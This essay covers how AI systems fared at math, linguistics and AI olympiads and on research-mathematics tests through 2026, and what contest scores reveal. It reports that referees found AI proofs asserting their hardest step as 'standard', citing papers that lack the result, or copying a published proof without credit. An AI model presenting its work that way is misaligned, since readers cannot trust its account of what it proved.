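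Part of the variation came from the order of the problems. Programs received them one at a time in random order and had to decide how long to spend on each before seeing the rest. Nakago proposes showing all the problems at the start, which would remove this source of luck. Another proposal is to accept several answers with a stated confidence in each. These changes might make the scoring harder to follow or help teams extract information about the hidden problems.

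Teams also copied one another. One publicly shared program scored 44 on the leaderboard. Shared programs quickly spread the best methods, according to alphai.cz, which also reports that the leading scores bunched together. Copying helps the field advance, which is one of the prize's aims, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which team had the best ideas.

### Whole-number answers

The third contest accepted any whole number from 0 to 99,999, so a random guess was almost never right. But a program could still find the right answer and fail to submit it. With 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once for about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, and with 100 attempts for about 49. Most teams chose between answers by voting, which fails when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give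 the same wrong one, a vote over thousands of attempts almost always picks the wrong answer, while a single attempt is right 30% of the time.

A right answer may also come from a method that works only by chance. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a follow-up contest to detect this. They turn a problem's solution into a short program with adjustable inputs. For a problem about a triangle, the program takes new side lengths and calculates the new answer. A model that solves the original but fails most of the variations has probably not used a reliable method.

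Entrants in the follow-up contest have to predict such failures from the model's internal workings. In early tests, two simple methods were right up to 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even without these predictions, the AIMO organisers could generate variations to check a winning program more thoroughly, though the variations would not show whether the program could write a proof.

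### The same problems with o3

In 2025, the AIMO organisers and OpenAI tested o3 on the second contest's problems to find out how far behind the open models were. Nitarach reports that o3 could solve all 50 with enough computing power, compared with 34 for the best program in the Kaggle contest.

The 16-point gap reflects a difference in models and a large difference in hardware. In a later evaluation by the organisers, a combination of public systems found the right answers to 47 of the 50 problems over a very large number of attempts, according to alphai.cz. A team would have needed a way to recognise the right attempts to submit all 47, but the result shows that open models could produce nearly all the answers and that much of the gap came from limited hardware and the difficulty of choosing between attempts.

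*AIMO Remarks*, the abstract of a talk at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, concluded that open models were rapidly catching up on tasks where researchers agreed on a benchmark. That trend has largely continued on olympiad problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* found that the open model Kimi K3 earned full marks on three 2026 olympiads in the study's harness and nearly matched GPT-5.6 on the chemistry olympiad.

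Results on research problems were very different. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and a harness built on it solved nine for $1,888. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025. Kimi K3 was tested in only one harness, and a better one might have helped, but the open models' success at olympiads does not mean they have caught up everywhere.

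### A separate track at the AI olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, companies run their AI systems on any hardware they like, while the organisers release the tasks and score the submissions. Contestants write code that trains a machine-learning model, and Kaggle runs everyone's code on the same kind of GPU. A company can therefore use more computing power to write the code but cannot run the finished code on a faster machine. Each system has 50 submissions per task, and each submission should run in under 30 minutes.

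Closed models can enter the IOAI contest, but only models that the public can download or use are eligible for gold, silver and bronze awards, so that the jury can reproduce the results. A company's unreleased model receives a ranking for reference. IOAI's *AI Model Track* requires companies seeking a medal to hand over timestamped records of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and of any instructions people wrote, so that the jury can check for human help. The jury keeps these records confidential. The IMO, by contrast, has publicly confirmed only the scores of its AI entrants' solutions.

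A company cannot withdraw after taking part in a session, but it has 48 hours after seeing its results to decide whether to appear under a pseudonym. Readers will therefore know how many systems did badly, though not who made them. This partly solves the problem of silent withdrawals.

The track is much less useful for comparing AI with people. IOAI ranks the systems separately and publishes only percentiles, based on scores scaled to the best AI result on each task. A percentile shows how many rivals a system beat but not by how much, and the top system would rank first even if every system did badly. The rules leave any comparison with students to IOAI, which promises to make it only in "bounded form". This protects the students from unwelcome headlines but removes much of the human baseline.

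### Linguistics puzzles under two sets of conditions

At the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), school pupils work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on the five individual problems from 2026. Members of the IOL jury uploaded the problems to a private server, and neither the entrants nor the other organisers saw them. Over a month, 46 teams made 731 submissions. Each program ran offline on one small GPU for at most 30 minutes.

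Software scored the answers on exact matches and on how many short strings of characters they shared with the correct answer, then took the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). The winning program scored 12.4 for exact matches and 31.6 for shared characters, for a combined score of 19.8. That was more than twice the organisers' own result with the same Qwen model. One improvement was to switch off a default setting that discouraged repetition, since words in these languages often repeat the same characters.

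Sánchez and colleagues also tested larger models without the hardware limit, then had IOL jurors mark solutions from five systems. The jurors did not know which model had written each solution. They used the same marking schemes as for students, giving points for explanations as well as answers.

| System | Software's score | Jury's score | Place among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | Gold, equal to fourth of 255 |
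| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 | Silver |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 33.5 | 20.3 | Below honourable mention |
| Contest winner | 19.8 | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |
| Contest's 11th-placed program | 14.6 | 2.5 | Bottom 5% |

The software put the systems in the right order but gave the weaker three 12 to 14 points too many. It rewarded nearly correct words and ignored the explanations. The jurors could also see when a system had no consistent theory. On one problem, Gemini explained some colour words with a wrong rule, then gave the right rule when asked directly in a later question how the words were formed.

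Testing closed models separately avoids excluding them, but the two groups in the table worked under very different conditions. The gap between Claude and the contest winner therefore reflects differences in money and hardware as well as in the models. The mid-sized models also had an unfair advantage over an ordinary entrant, because the researchers checked the models' answers against the solutions and chose the best ones.

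The contest had the same trouble with copying as the AIMO Prize. Entrants had to make their programs public, and the first- and fifth-placed programs, which scored 19.8 and 16.7, were identical except for spaces and line breaks. If chance alone can produce a three-point gap, the order of the top four, all within two points of each other, is very weak evidence of which program was best.

### Who pays

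Organisers who run the AI systems themselves need someone to pay for the hardware, and organisers who don't run them may still charge for entry. At the IOAI, each organisation can enter one model free and each sponsor two. Further models cost €25,000 each, up to three per organisation. A rich company can therefore buy extra chances of a good result. If entrants can choose a pseudonym for each model separately, the company could also put its name only on its best one. Entrants can also propose a representative for the jury, but the olympiad's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions.

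The AIMO Prize pays its winners, and its sponsor is a trading firm with less obvious reason to favour a particular model. The IOL-AI Challenge is less clear, because the AI company Cohere paid for the computing and some of the organisers work at its research lab. But there is little sign that the sponsorship helped Cohere's model, Command A+, which scored 19.4 in the test without hardware limits, below most of the other large open models.

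## How much a single contest can tell

Luck could move a program up or down the AIMO leaderboard even though each run covered 50 problems, and the IMO has only six. In August 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the year's two AI gold-medal scores had revealed very little, mainly because of which six problems happened to be on the exam.

### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

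Burnham had published his forecasts before the contest. Epoch AI published his warning that medals are "a fickle metric", because the cutoff depends only on human scores, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. He was mainly looking for signs of creativity. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, which almost no contestants managed, but it did so by repeatedly applying the given condition in a long case-by-case analysis. Burnham doubted this ability would be much use in most interesting mathematics.

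He estimated a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold in 2025, provided Google released a result, and a 60% chance that some language model would solve at least three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

Google reported a language model's score instead of AlphaProof's, so nobody could test the 70% forecast. The event forecast at 5% happened, because both companies' models solved Problem 3. But in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that the problem was unusually easy for a Problem 3. He relied on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which the olympiad coach Evan Chen uses to rate problems from 5 to 50 in steps of five.

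| Problem | Subject | Rating | Burnham's view of the problem | The AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight cracks it | Long algebra in place of the insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Much the same as human solutions |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Much the same as human solutions |
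| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Much the same as human solutions |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or below and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other paper had included at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been rated 50. A system that could solve problems rated up to 30 and a much better one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points.

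AI systems had already solved problems above the lower end of that gap. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved that year's IMO Problem 6, rated 40. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO in one of MathArena's four tries and earned partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. For each try, the model chose the best of 32 solutions, so an ordinary user wouldn't get quite the same results. Burnham concluded that the five solved problems showed incremental progress, and that the failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

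He also read the proofs. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of dots with lines. A person can notice that, in a large enough triangle, one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating the step leaves a case small enough to check by hand. The AI systems reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Problem 3 is about a function that satisfies a divisibility condition for all positive whole numbers. Trying prime numbers is a natural first step, and it leads to the solution.

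Readers disagreed about how much this diminished the result. Some pointed to the 5% forecast and said a general-purpose language model had done something Burnham himself had thought very unlikely. Others replied that the surprise was mostly due to Problem 3 being easy.

The ratings are also less reliable for machines than for people. Problem 1 had the lowest rating on the paper, yet MathArena found that no publicly available model could solve it, while the two experimental models did. Burnham guessed that solving it just took more thinking time. He may be right, but a problem that only the new models solved is some evidence of progress, even if a good student finds it easy. His broader point still holds, because Problem 1 doesn't show how the new models would have done on problems rated 35 or 40.

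Burnham did credit the models with reliability. Each company submitted one proof per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps. He thought this mattered beyond mathematics, in work where people can recognise a good answer but no program can check it.

### How the cutoff moves

The IMO gold cutoff was 35 points in 2025, the value of five complete solutions, and 29 in 2026, one point more than the value of four. Press reports of how many students reached the cutoff are sometimes wrong. VnExpress' *Chinese teen with cerebral palsy stuns world with back-to-back Math Olympiad golds* puts the number of gold medallists in 2025 at 67, but the IMO's *Results* lists 72.

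The official rankings also show how many students tied at the cutoff. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2025 ranks a contestant with 35 points 27th, so 26 people scored higher and the other 46 gold medallists scored exactly 35. The 2026 edition ranks a contestant with 29 points 40th.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 630 | 666 |
| Gold cutoff | 35 | 29 |
| Gold medals | 72 | 55 |
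| Scored above the cutoff | 26 | 39 |
| Scored exactly the cutoff | 46 | 16 |

The IMO has no tiebreak, so everyone on the same score gets the same medal. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that the jury of team leaders votes on the boundaries, and that since 2015 it has seen only the number of medals each choice would produce, without the scores. In 2025 the jury gave out 321 medals, of which a sixth, or about 54, should ideally have been gold. It could award 72 golds with a cutoff of 35 or 26 with a cutoff of 36, and it chose 35, which came closer to the ideal. If it had chosen 36, OpenAI and Google, which both scored 35, would have had silver-medal scores for the same proofs.

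The gold cutoff at the International Mathematical Olympiad has ranged from 24 to 35 points since 2000. Google's 28 points in 2024 fell one point short of gold, but would have earned it in 2015, 2017 or 2021. NVIDIA's 30 points earned gold in 2026, but would have earned silver in 2025. In 1987, gold required a perfect score, which 22 contestants achieved.

Some of this movement is useful, since a lower cutoff partly makes up for a harder paper. But the cutoff reflects only how hard the paper was for students. If a paper has an extra geometry problem that students struggle with but an AI system can solve by algebra, the cutoff falls while the system's score does not. The coordinator sragavan99 thought the papers varied so much from year to year that a perfect comparison of AI models a year apart was "essentially impossible". Scores on each problem are more informative than the medal because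 they show what kind of problem a system solved.

### One run on six problems

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each of five problems, independently, and no chance of solving the sixth. To reach a gold cutoff of 35, it must solve all five, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even a system this reliable would therefore miss gold about two times in five.

Suppose the system also always gets one point for a partial attempt at the sixth problem. The extra point makes no difference if the cutoff for gold is 35. If the cutoff is 29, four complete solutions and the extra point are enough, and the chance of gold rises to about 92%, even though the system is no better at mathematics.

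A weaker system with a 70% chance of solving each of the five problems would win gold about 17% of the time at a cutoff of 35. Someone who initially thought either system equally likely to have sat the exam should, after a gold, consider the better one about 3.5 times as likely as the weaker one. After a miss, they should consider the weaker one about twice as likely. Either result is evidence of which system sat the exam, but not enough to justify much confidence.

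Five correct proofs out of five are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a system with a 55% chance of solving each problem would still solve all five about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A model that is weak at combinatorics, for example, could fail two problems on one exam paper and none on the next.

Cline warned that IMO problems are "not a stable population estimate", meaning that six of them are a poor sample for estimating a model's general ability. It also found that rewording the instructions, retrying or having trouble with a model provider could shift scores slightly.

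The same arithmetic applies to students, but the people selecting them usually have more evidence. According to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), American team members qualify through a series of contests that starts with about 300,000 entrants. Researchers can also combine several contests to judge an AI model. Epoch AI put the problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO and IMO on one difficulty scale and worked out how well models did at each level.

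Several models scored above 95% on problems rated 2 to 5, which covers most of the AIME. GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest AIME problems, rated 6, but solved each one at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI therefore attributed the remaining failures to unreliability rather than a lack of ability. The experimental gold-medal models had solved all five IMO problems rated 7 or 8. No model had solved either of the two problems rated 9.

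Two problems are a very small sample, so Epoch AI tried the public version of Deep Think on two more from the 2024 IMO: Problem 6, which AlphaProof had solved (rated 9), and the problem about Turbo the snail (rated 8). Deep Think failed both in all ten attempts. This supports Burnham's view that harder problems remained out of reach in 2025, but not conclusively, because the public version was weaker than the one that had earned 35 points. Google reported that the public version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, compared with 83% for the contest version.

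### Betting on an AI gold medal

Forecasters had for years liked to predict when an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO, because it sounds like a clear event with a known date. The IMO Grand Challenge had one of the strictest definitions, which included an open-source requirement. The 2025 results met some of the other definitions forecasters used, but not all.

The best-known disagreement was between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In November 2021 they each estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano also estimated a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

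Christiano set out the terms in a later post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wanted the Grand Challenge's time limits and other conditions to apply. Yudkowsky rejected the open-source requirement as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and his forecast covered only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. No money was at stake. Yudkowsky's 16% probability of a gold was twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold would double the weight of Yudkowsky's forecasting record relative to Christiano's, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

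Commenters on the post anticipated much of what happened in 2025. One, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another olympiad, thought an AI system was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. The commenter noted that four of the five easiest problems in 2015 suited mechanical methods, so a specialised program might have scored 35 points that year without coming close to solving Problem 6, which was on combinatorics. Christiano agreed that a system with four chances at gold would probably get at least one favourable paper. Burnham made much the same complaint about the 2025 paper, but he was discussing language models.

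Christiano had fixed a rule for identifying the hardest problem. It was normally Problem 6, but it was Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 didn't count and its failure on Problem 3 did. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6, which neither OpenAI nor Google solved. AI had therefore achieved the gold that Christiano thought unlikely, but the announced results did not include a solution to the hardest problem, which he thought even less likely.

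The open-source condition would also have changed the verdict, because neither company had released its model before the contest, so neither result met the Grand Challenge's terms. On Manifold, where people trade forecasts using play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

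Other questions had quite different odds. Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff* appears beside a question that required the winning model to have been published before the 2025 IMO, and traders gave that a 9% chance. Such wording is awkward to apply to Huang and Yang's result, because their model was already public but the harness that helped it solve five problems came later.

A forecaster could also rule out nearly every system by restricting its training. In the discussion of *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter gave a 30–35% chance to a system that had not trained on any past contest problems. Google's 2025 model wouldn't qualify, because the company had given it a collection of worked solutions. The commenter worried about contamination, but the condition would also exclude practising on past problems, which every serious contestant does.

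The 2025 results showed that language models could earn a gold-medal score under the students' time limit. They did much less to settle the larger disagreement behind the bet. Christiano had written that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he planned a smaller change if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also thought the bet revealed little about whether AI progress is generally smooth, since few people had been working on theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

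### After full marks

The perfect AI scores of 2026 answered the question that the previous year's paper had left open. The 2026 paper had more than one problem that strong students couldn't solve. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) reports that the British team came equal eighth out of 117 and that one member had a perfect score. The other five members earned a total of one point on Problem 3 and four on Problem 6. An AI system with a perfect score of 42 had solved both problems.

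The best systems have now saturated the IMO, but it can still distinguish among weaker models and harnesses, as the AutoFyn results show. It can also show how cheaply a system can reach a given score, or how small a model can reach it.

Speed is another possible measure. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system had selected each of its four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of the session. The organisers could use time to rank systems with perfect scores, but they would also have to limit the hardware.

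Repeated runs can measure reliability. Claude Fable 5 scored the full 42 points in all three of its runs in the AutoFyn harness, for a total of 18 complete solutions. A system with an 85% chance of solving each problem would do the same about one time in 20, even though it would get full marks in only about 38% of single runs. More runs would reduce the uncertainty only for these six problems, and a model that solves them every time might still fail on next year's.

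Olympiads in other school subjects also appear to leave little room for models to improve. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports that GPT-5.6 in the study's harness earned full marks on the 2026 physics and informatics olympiads, and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry. Results were less uniform in *ScienceArena* (2026), which tested models on exams from several science olympiads. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the 2025 physics theory exam, slightly more than the best student. On the 2025 chemistry exam, the best model scored 48.95 out of 60, well above the gold cutoff but below the winning student's 57.1. The two studies used different exams and set-ups, so the rise in chemistry scores isn't a clean measure of progress.

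AI systems still have room to improve their scores in some human contests. On the 2026 linguistics problems, Claude Opus 4.8 reached gold but fell well short of full marks. AtCoder's heuristic contests also leave room for higher scores, but comparisons with people may soon be of little use there, since OpenAI's system has already beaten all the human finalists. The former jury member who commented on Christiano's post described the Romanian Master of Mathematics as a harder version of the IMO. The two contests share many problem selectors, so the Romanian contest would probably remain a useful test for only a little longer.

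Gold at the IMO, a long-term goal for AI in 2021, has accordingly become a minimum standard. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Burnham asked Daniel Litt for the hardest mathematics problem that AI could solve. Litt replied that nearly every frontier model had reached gold at the last IMO, and called this "a pretty good baseline" for what to expect.

Burnham has since helped create FrontierMath Erdős, which was announced in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved that August. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget. There are no student scores to compare with theirs, because nobody had solved any of the problems when the test began.

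## Whether contest success carries over to other work

By the end of November 2026, AI systems had settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, and a mathematician working with one of these systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results answer doubts about research mathematics that experts raised in July 2025, when a test made up entirely of unsolved problems would have seemed pointless. Kevin Buzzard said then that he had seen no evidence of AI succeeding at research, and Daniel Litt, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis all cautioned against reading too much into an olympiad gold.

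It is a separate question whether the contest scores gave good reason to expect this. The scores could also be a poor guide to programming jobs and other work where nobody has prepared the question in advance.

### Ten questions from working mathematicians

First Proof is the nearest thing research mathematics has to an olympiad. It collects questions that mathematicians have answered in their own work but not yet published. In a trial round in February 2026, anyone could try the questions with any system, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts, and that its process was less clean than a controlled test would need.

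For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system that might store them, and not to work for AI companies during the project. The organisers also tried the problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems because their answers followed quickly from published work.

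Four systems took the test. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received the same short prompt for every problem. The other three were harnesses that university teams had built around public models. Terence Tao helped lead the team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers published the prompts, code, records and costs, far more than the IMO has published about its AI entrants.

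Thirty experts refereed the answers, two or three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. They graded each one as a journal might: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a colleague in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Referees could still disagree about that, but it matters more to a mathematician than whether an unfinished proof deserves two points or three.

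Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer in the top two grades. The best system, ProofCouncil, came from a team led from ETH Zurich. Castelvecchi (2026), in the Nature report *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, credits it with six solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven, and a later First Proof announcement implies seven. ChatGPT alone cost $117 for the whole test, and the UCLA harness cost $4,799.

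Nature's headline is a little unfair to the AI systems. The human score was ten out of ten by design, because every contributor had chosen a question they could already answer. A mathematician from another field would probably have solved very few of these questions in a day. The organisers had also looked for problems that standard methods wouldn't solve, so the results don't show what share of ordinary research questions AI could answer.

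Litt and OpenAI's Alexander Wei had both used human working time as a measure of difficulty. The contributors had recorded in advance how long their problems took, which allows a rough check on that measure. Problem 5, about an equation driven by random noise, took its authors four to five weeks. One system solved it by a different route, which impressed the referees. Problem 4, in geometry, took Larry Guth about a third of his working time over two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. For these two problems at least, human working time poorly predicted the difficulty for AI systems.

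Distance from earlier work may better predict which problems the systems solve. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2 was closely related to a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had recently published. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. Some solutions followed his paper almost line by line, including the labels on the diagram, without properly crediting it. Olympiad practice rewards the same skill of applying a known method to a problem in an unfamiliar form. The systems could sometimes do more than this, as Problem 5 shows.

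The referees also noticed that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail but gave little argument for the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A mathematician who used such a proof without checking it would be taking a considerable risk.

In October, First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June, reaching nine and seven. Together, the systems tested solved all ten problems. An improvement of two on a different set of ten could be luck, but the organisers allowed longer human proofs this time, so the problems were probably no easier. They also began to penalise wrong answers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. Knowing when to give up is a useful skill in research, and the IMO doesn't test it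 because it doesn't penalise wrong answers.

### From Erdős to Riemann

In May 2026, before the June test, an OpenAI system disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists further results from that summer. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. He said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more problems.

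Scores on research-level benchmarks rose just as quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI with answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the same month as the first AI golds at the IMO, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

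In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao made the same complaints about AI's successes with open problems as he had about contests. He added that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Without a list of the problems a system attempted, nobody can work out how often it succeeds.

*FrontierMath Erdős* provides such a list. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. That success rate is low, but two years earlier almost nobody would have expected a general-purpose model to solve any of these problems on its own for $300.

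A second estimate comes from OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted, and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

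They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Most of the results were general proofs, the kind of work Buzzard had doubted a machine could do without new ideas. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so the model hadn't mainly been searching for a single object that broke a rule.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. He released it as a Lean proof instead of a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

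Alpöge describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a collaboration, although Euronews credited AI in its headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A contest would have banned that kind of guidance. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, while First Proof and *FrontierMath Erdős* are better evidence of what models can do alone.

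### Whether the gold medals predicted this

People who took the 2025 olympiad scores as a sign that research would soon follow were right. The Erdős result came only ten months after the first gold-medal scores. Asher had predicted on the Lean forum that a model this strong could start doing research once connected to Lean. That forecast turned out to be fairly close, though it sounded rash at the time. Litt had also allowed for this possibility, saying the remaining obstacles might soon be solved.

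But a correct forecast doesn't prove that the contest scores were a good basis for it. AI models were improving at almost everything in those months, so a forecaster looking only at their progress in writing software might have reached the same conclusion. The best Tier 4 score in July 2025 also suggests that the sceptics were right about the public models of the time, which had much further to go in research-level mathematics than in school contests.

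A better test is whether the systems with the highest contest scores also do best at research. By 2026 this was hard to check because so many systems scored nearly full marks. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved only about half of First Proof's June problems.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems using the Humanize project's harness. On First Proof's ten October problems, an entry also called Humanize that used the same model solved none, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness. The two versions of Humanize may have differed, and ten problems are a small sample, but a gap of seven is hard to attribute to luck, and olympiad scores would have given little reason to expect it.

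Contests seem more useful for ruling systems out than for predicting which will succeed at other work. A system that can't complete a school-level proof is unlikely to produce a research paper, but one with a perfect score might do very well at research or fail completely.

Even First Proof covers only part of a mathematician's work. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing for it. All their questions are fully stated and known to have solutions. In that respect the questions are closer to olympiad problems than to the fuzzy, half-formed lemmas Joseph Myers described.

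### Contest programs and a day's work

Programming offers a more direct comparison, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed real tasks for its own researchers in October 2026. By then, an OpenAI system had solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals and beaten all the human finalists at AtCoder.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

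The 25% is surprising if contest programming is a good guide to programming in general. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs, which is mostly not programming, than at writing code for serving models. A likely explanation is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, run fast on particular hardware and meet requirements that nobody has fully written down. A contest program only needs to pass its tests, and its author can then throw it away.

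METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the longest horizon for a public model at 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

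| Measure | Length for a person | How success is decided | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 12 problems in five hours, for a team of three | Hidden tests | All 12 solved |
| METR's harder tasks, 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Checkable answers | About half completed |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 2–4 hours | OpenAI's estimate of completion without human help | 46% |
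| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate of completion without human help | 35% |

Models completed about half of METR's tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and about half of OpenAI's that would take two to four hours, a difference in length of roughly seven to 13 times. That factor is very rough because the models and methods were different and OpenAI had to estimate how long each task would take a person. But the gap is large and in the direction Myers's argument would suggest. Models can work alone for much longer when someone has defined the task and its answer precisely.

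METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

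The training method may explain why AI does better in contests than in some other work. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its answer is right, which is easy to arrange if a program can check the answer and difficult if a good choice takes months to show results. Contest problems are among the easiest tasks to train on this way, so contest scores may show AI close to its best.

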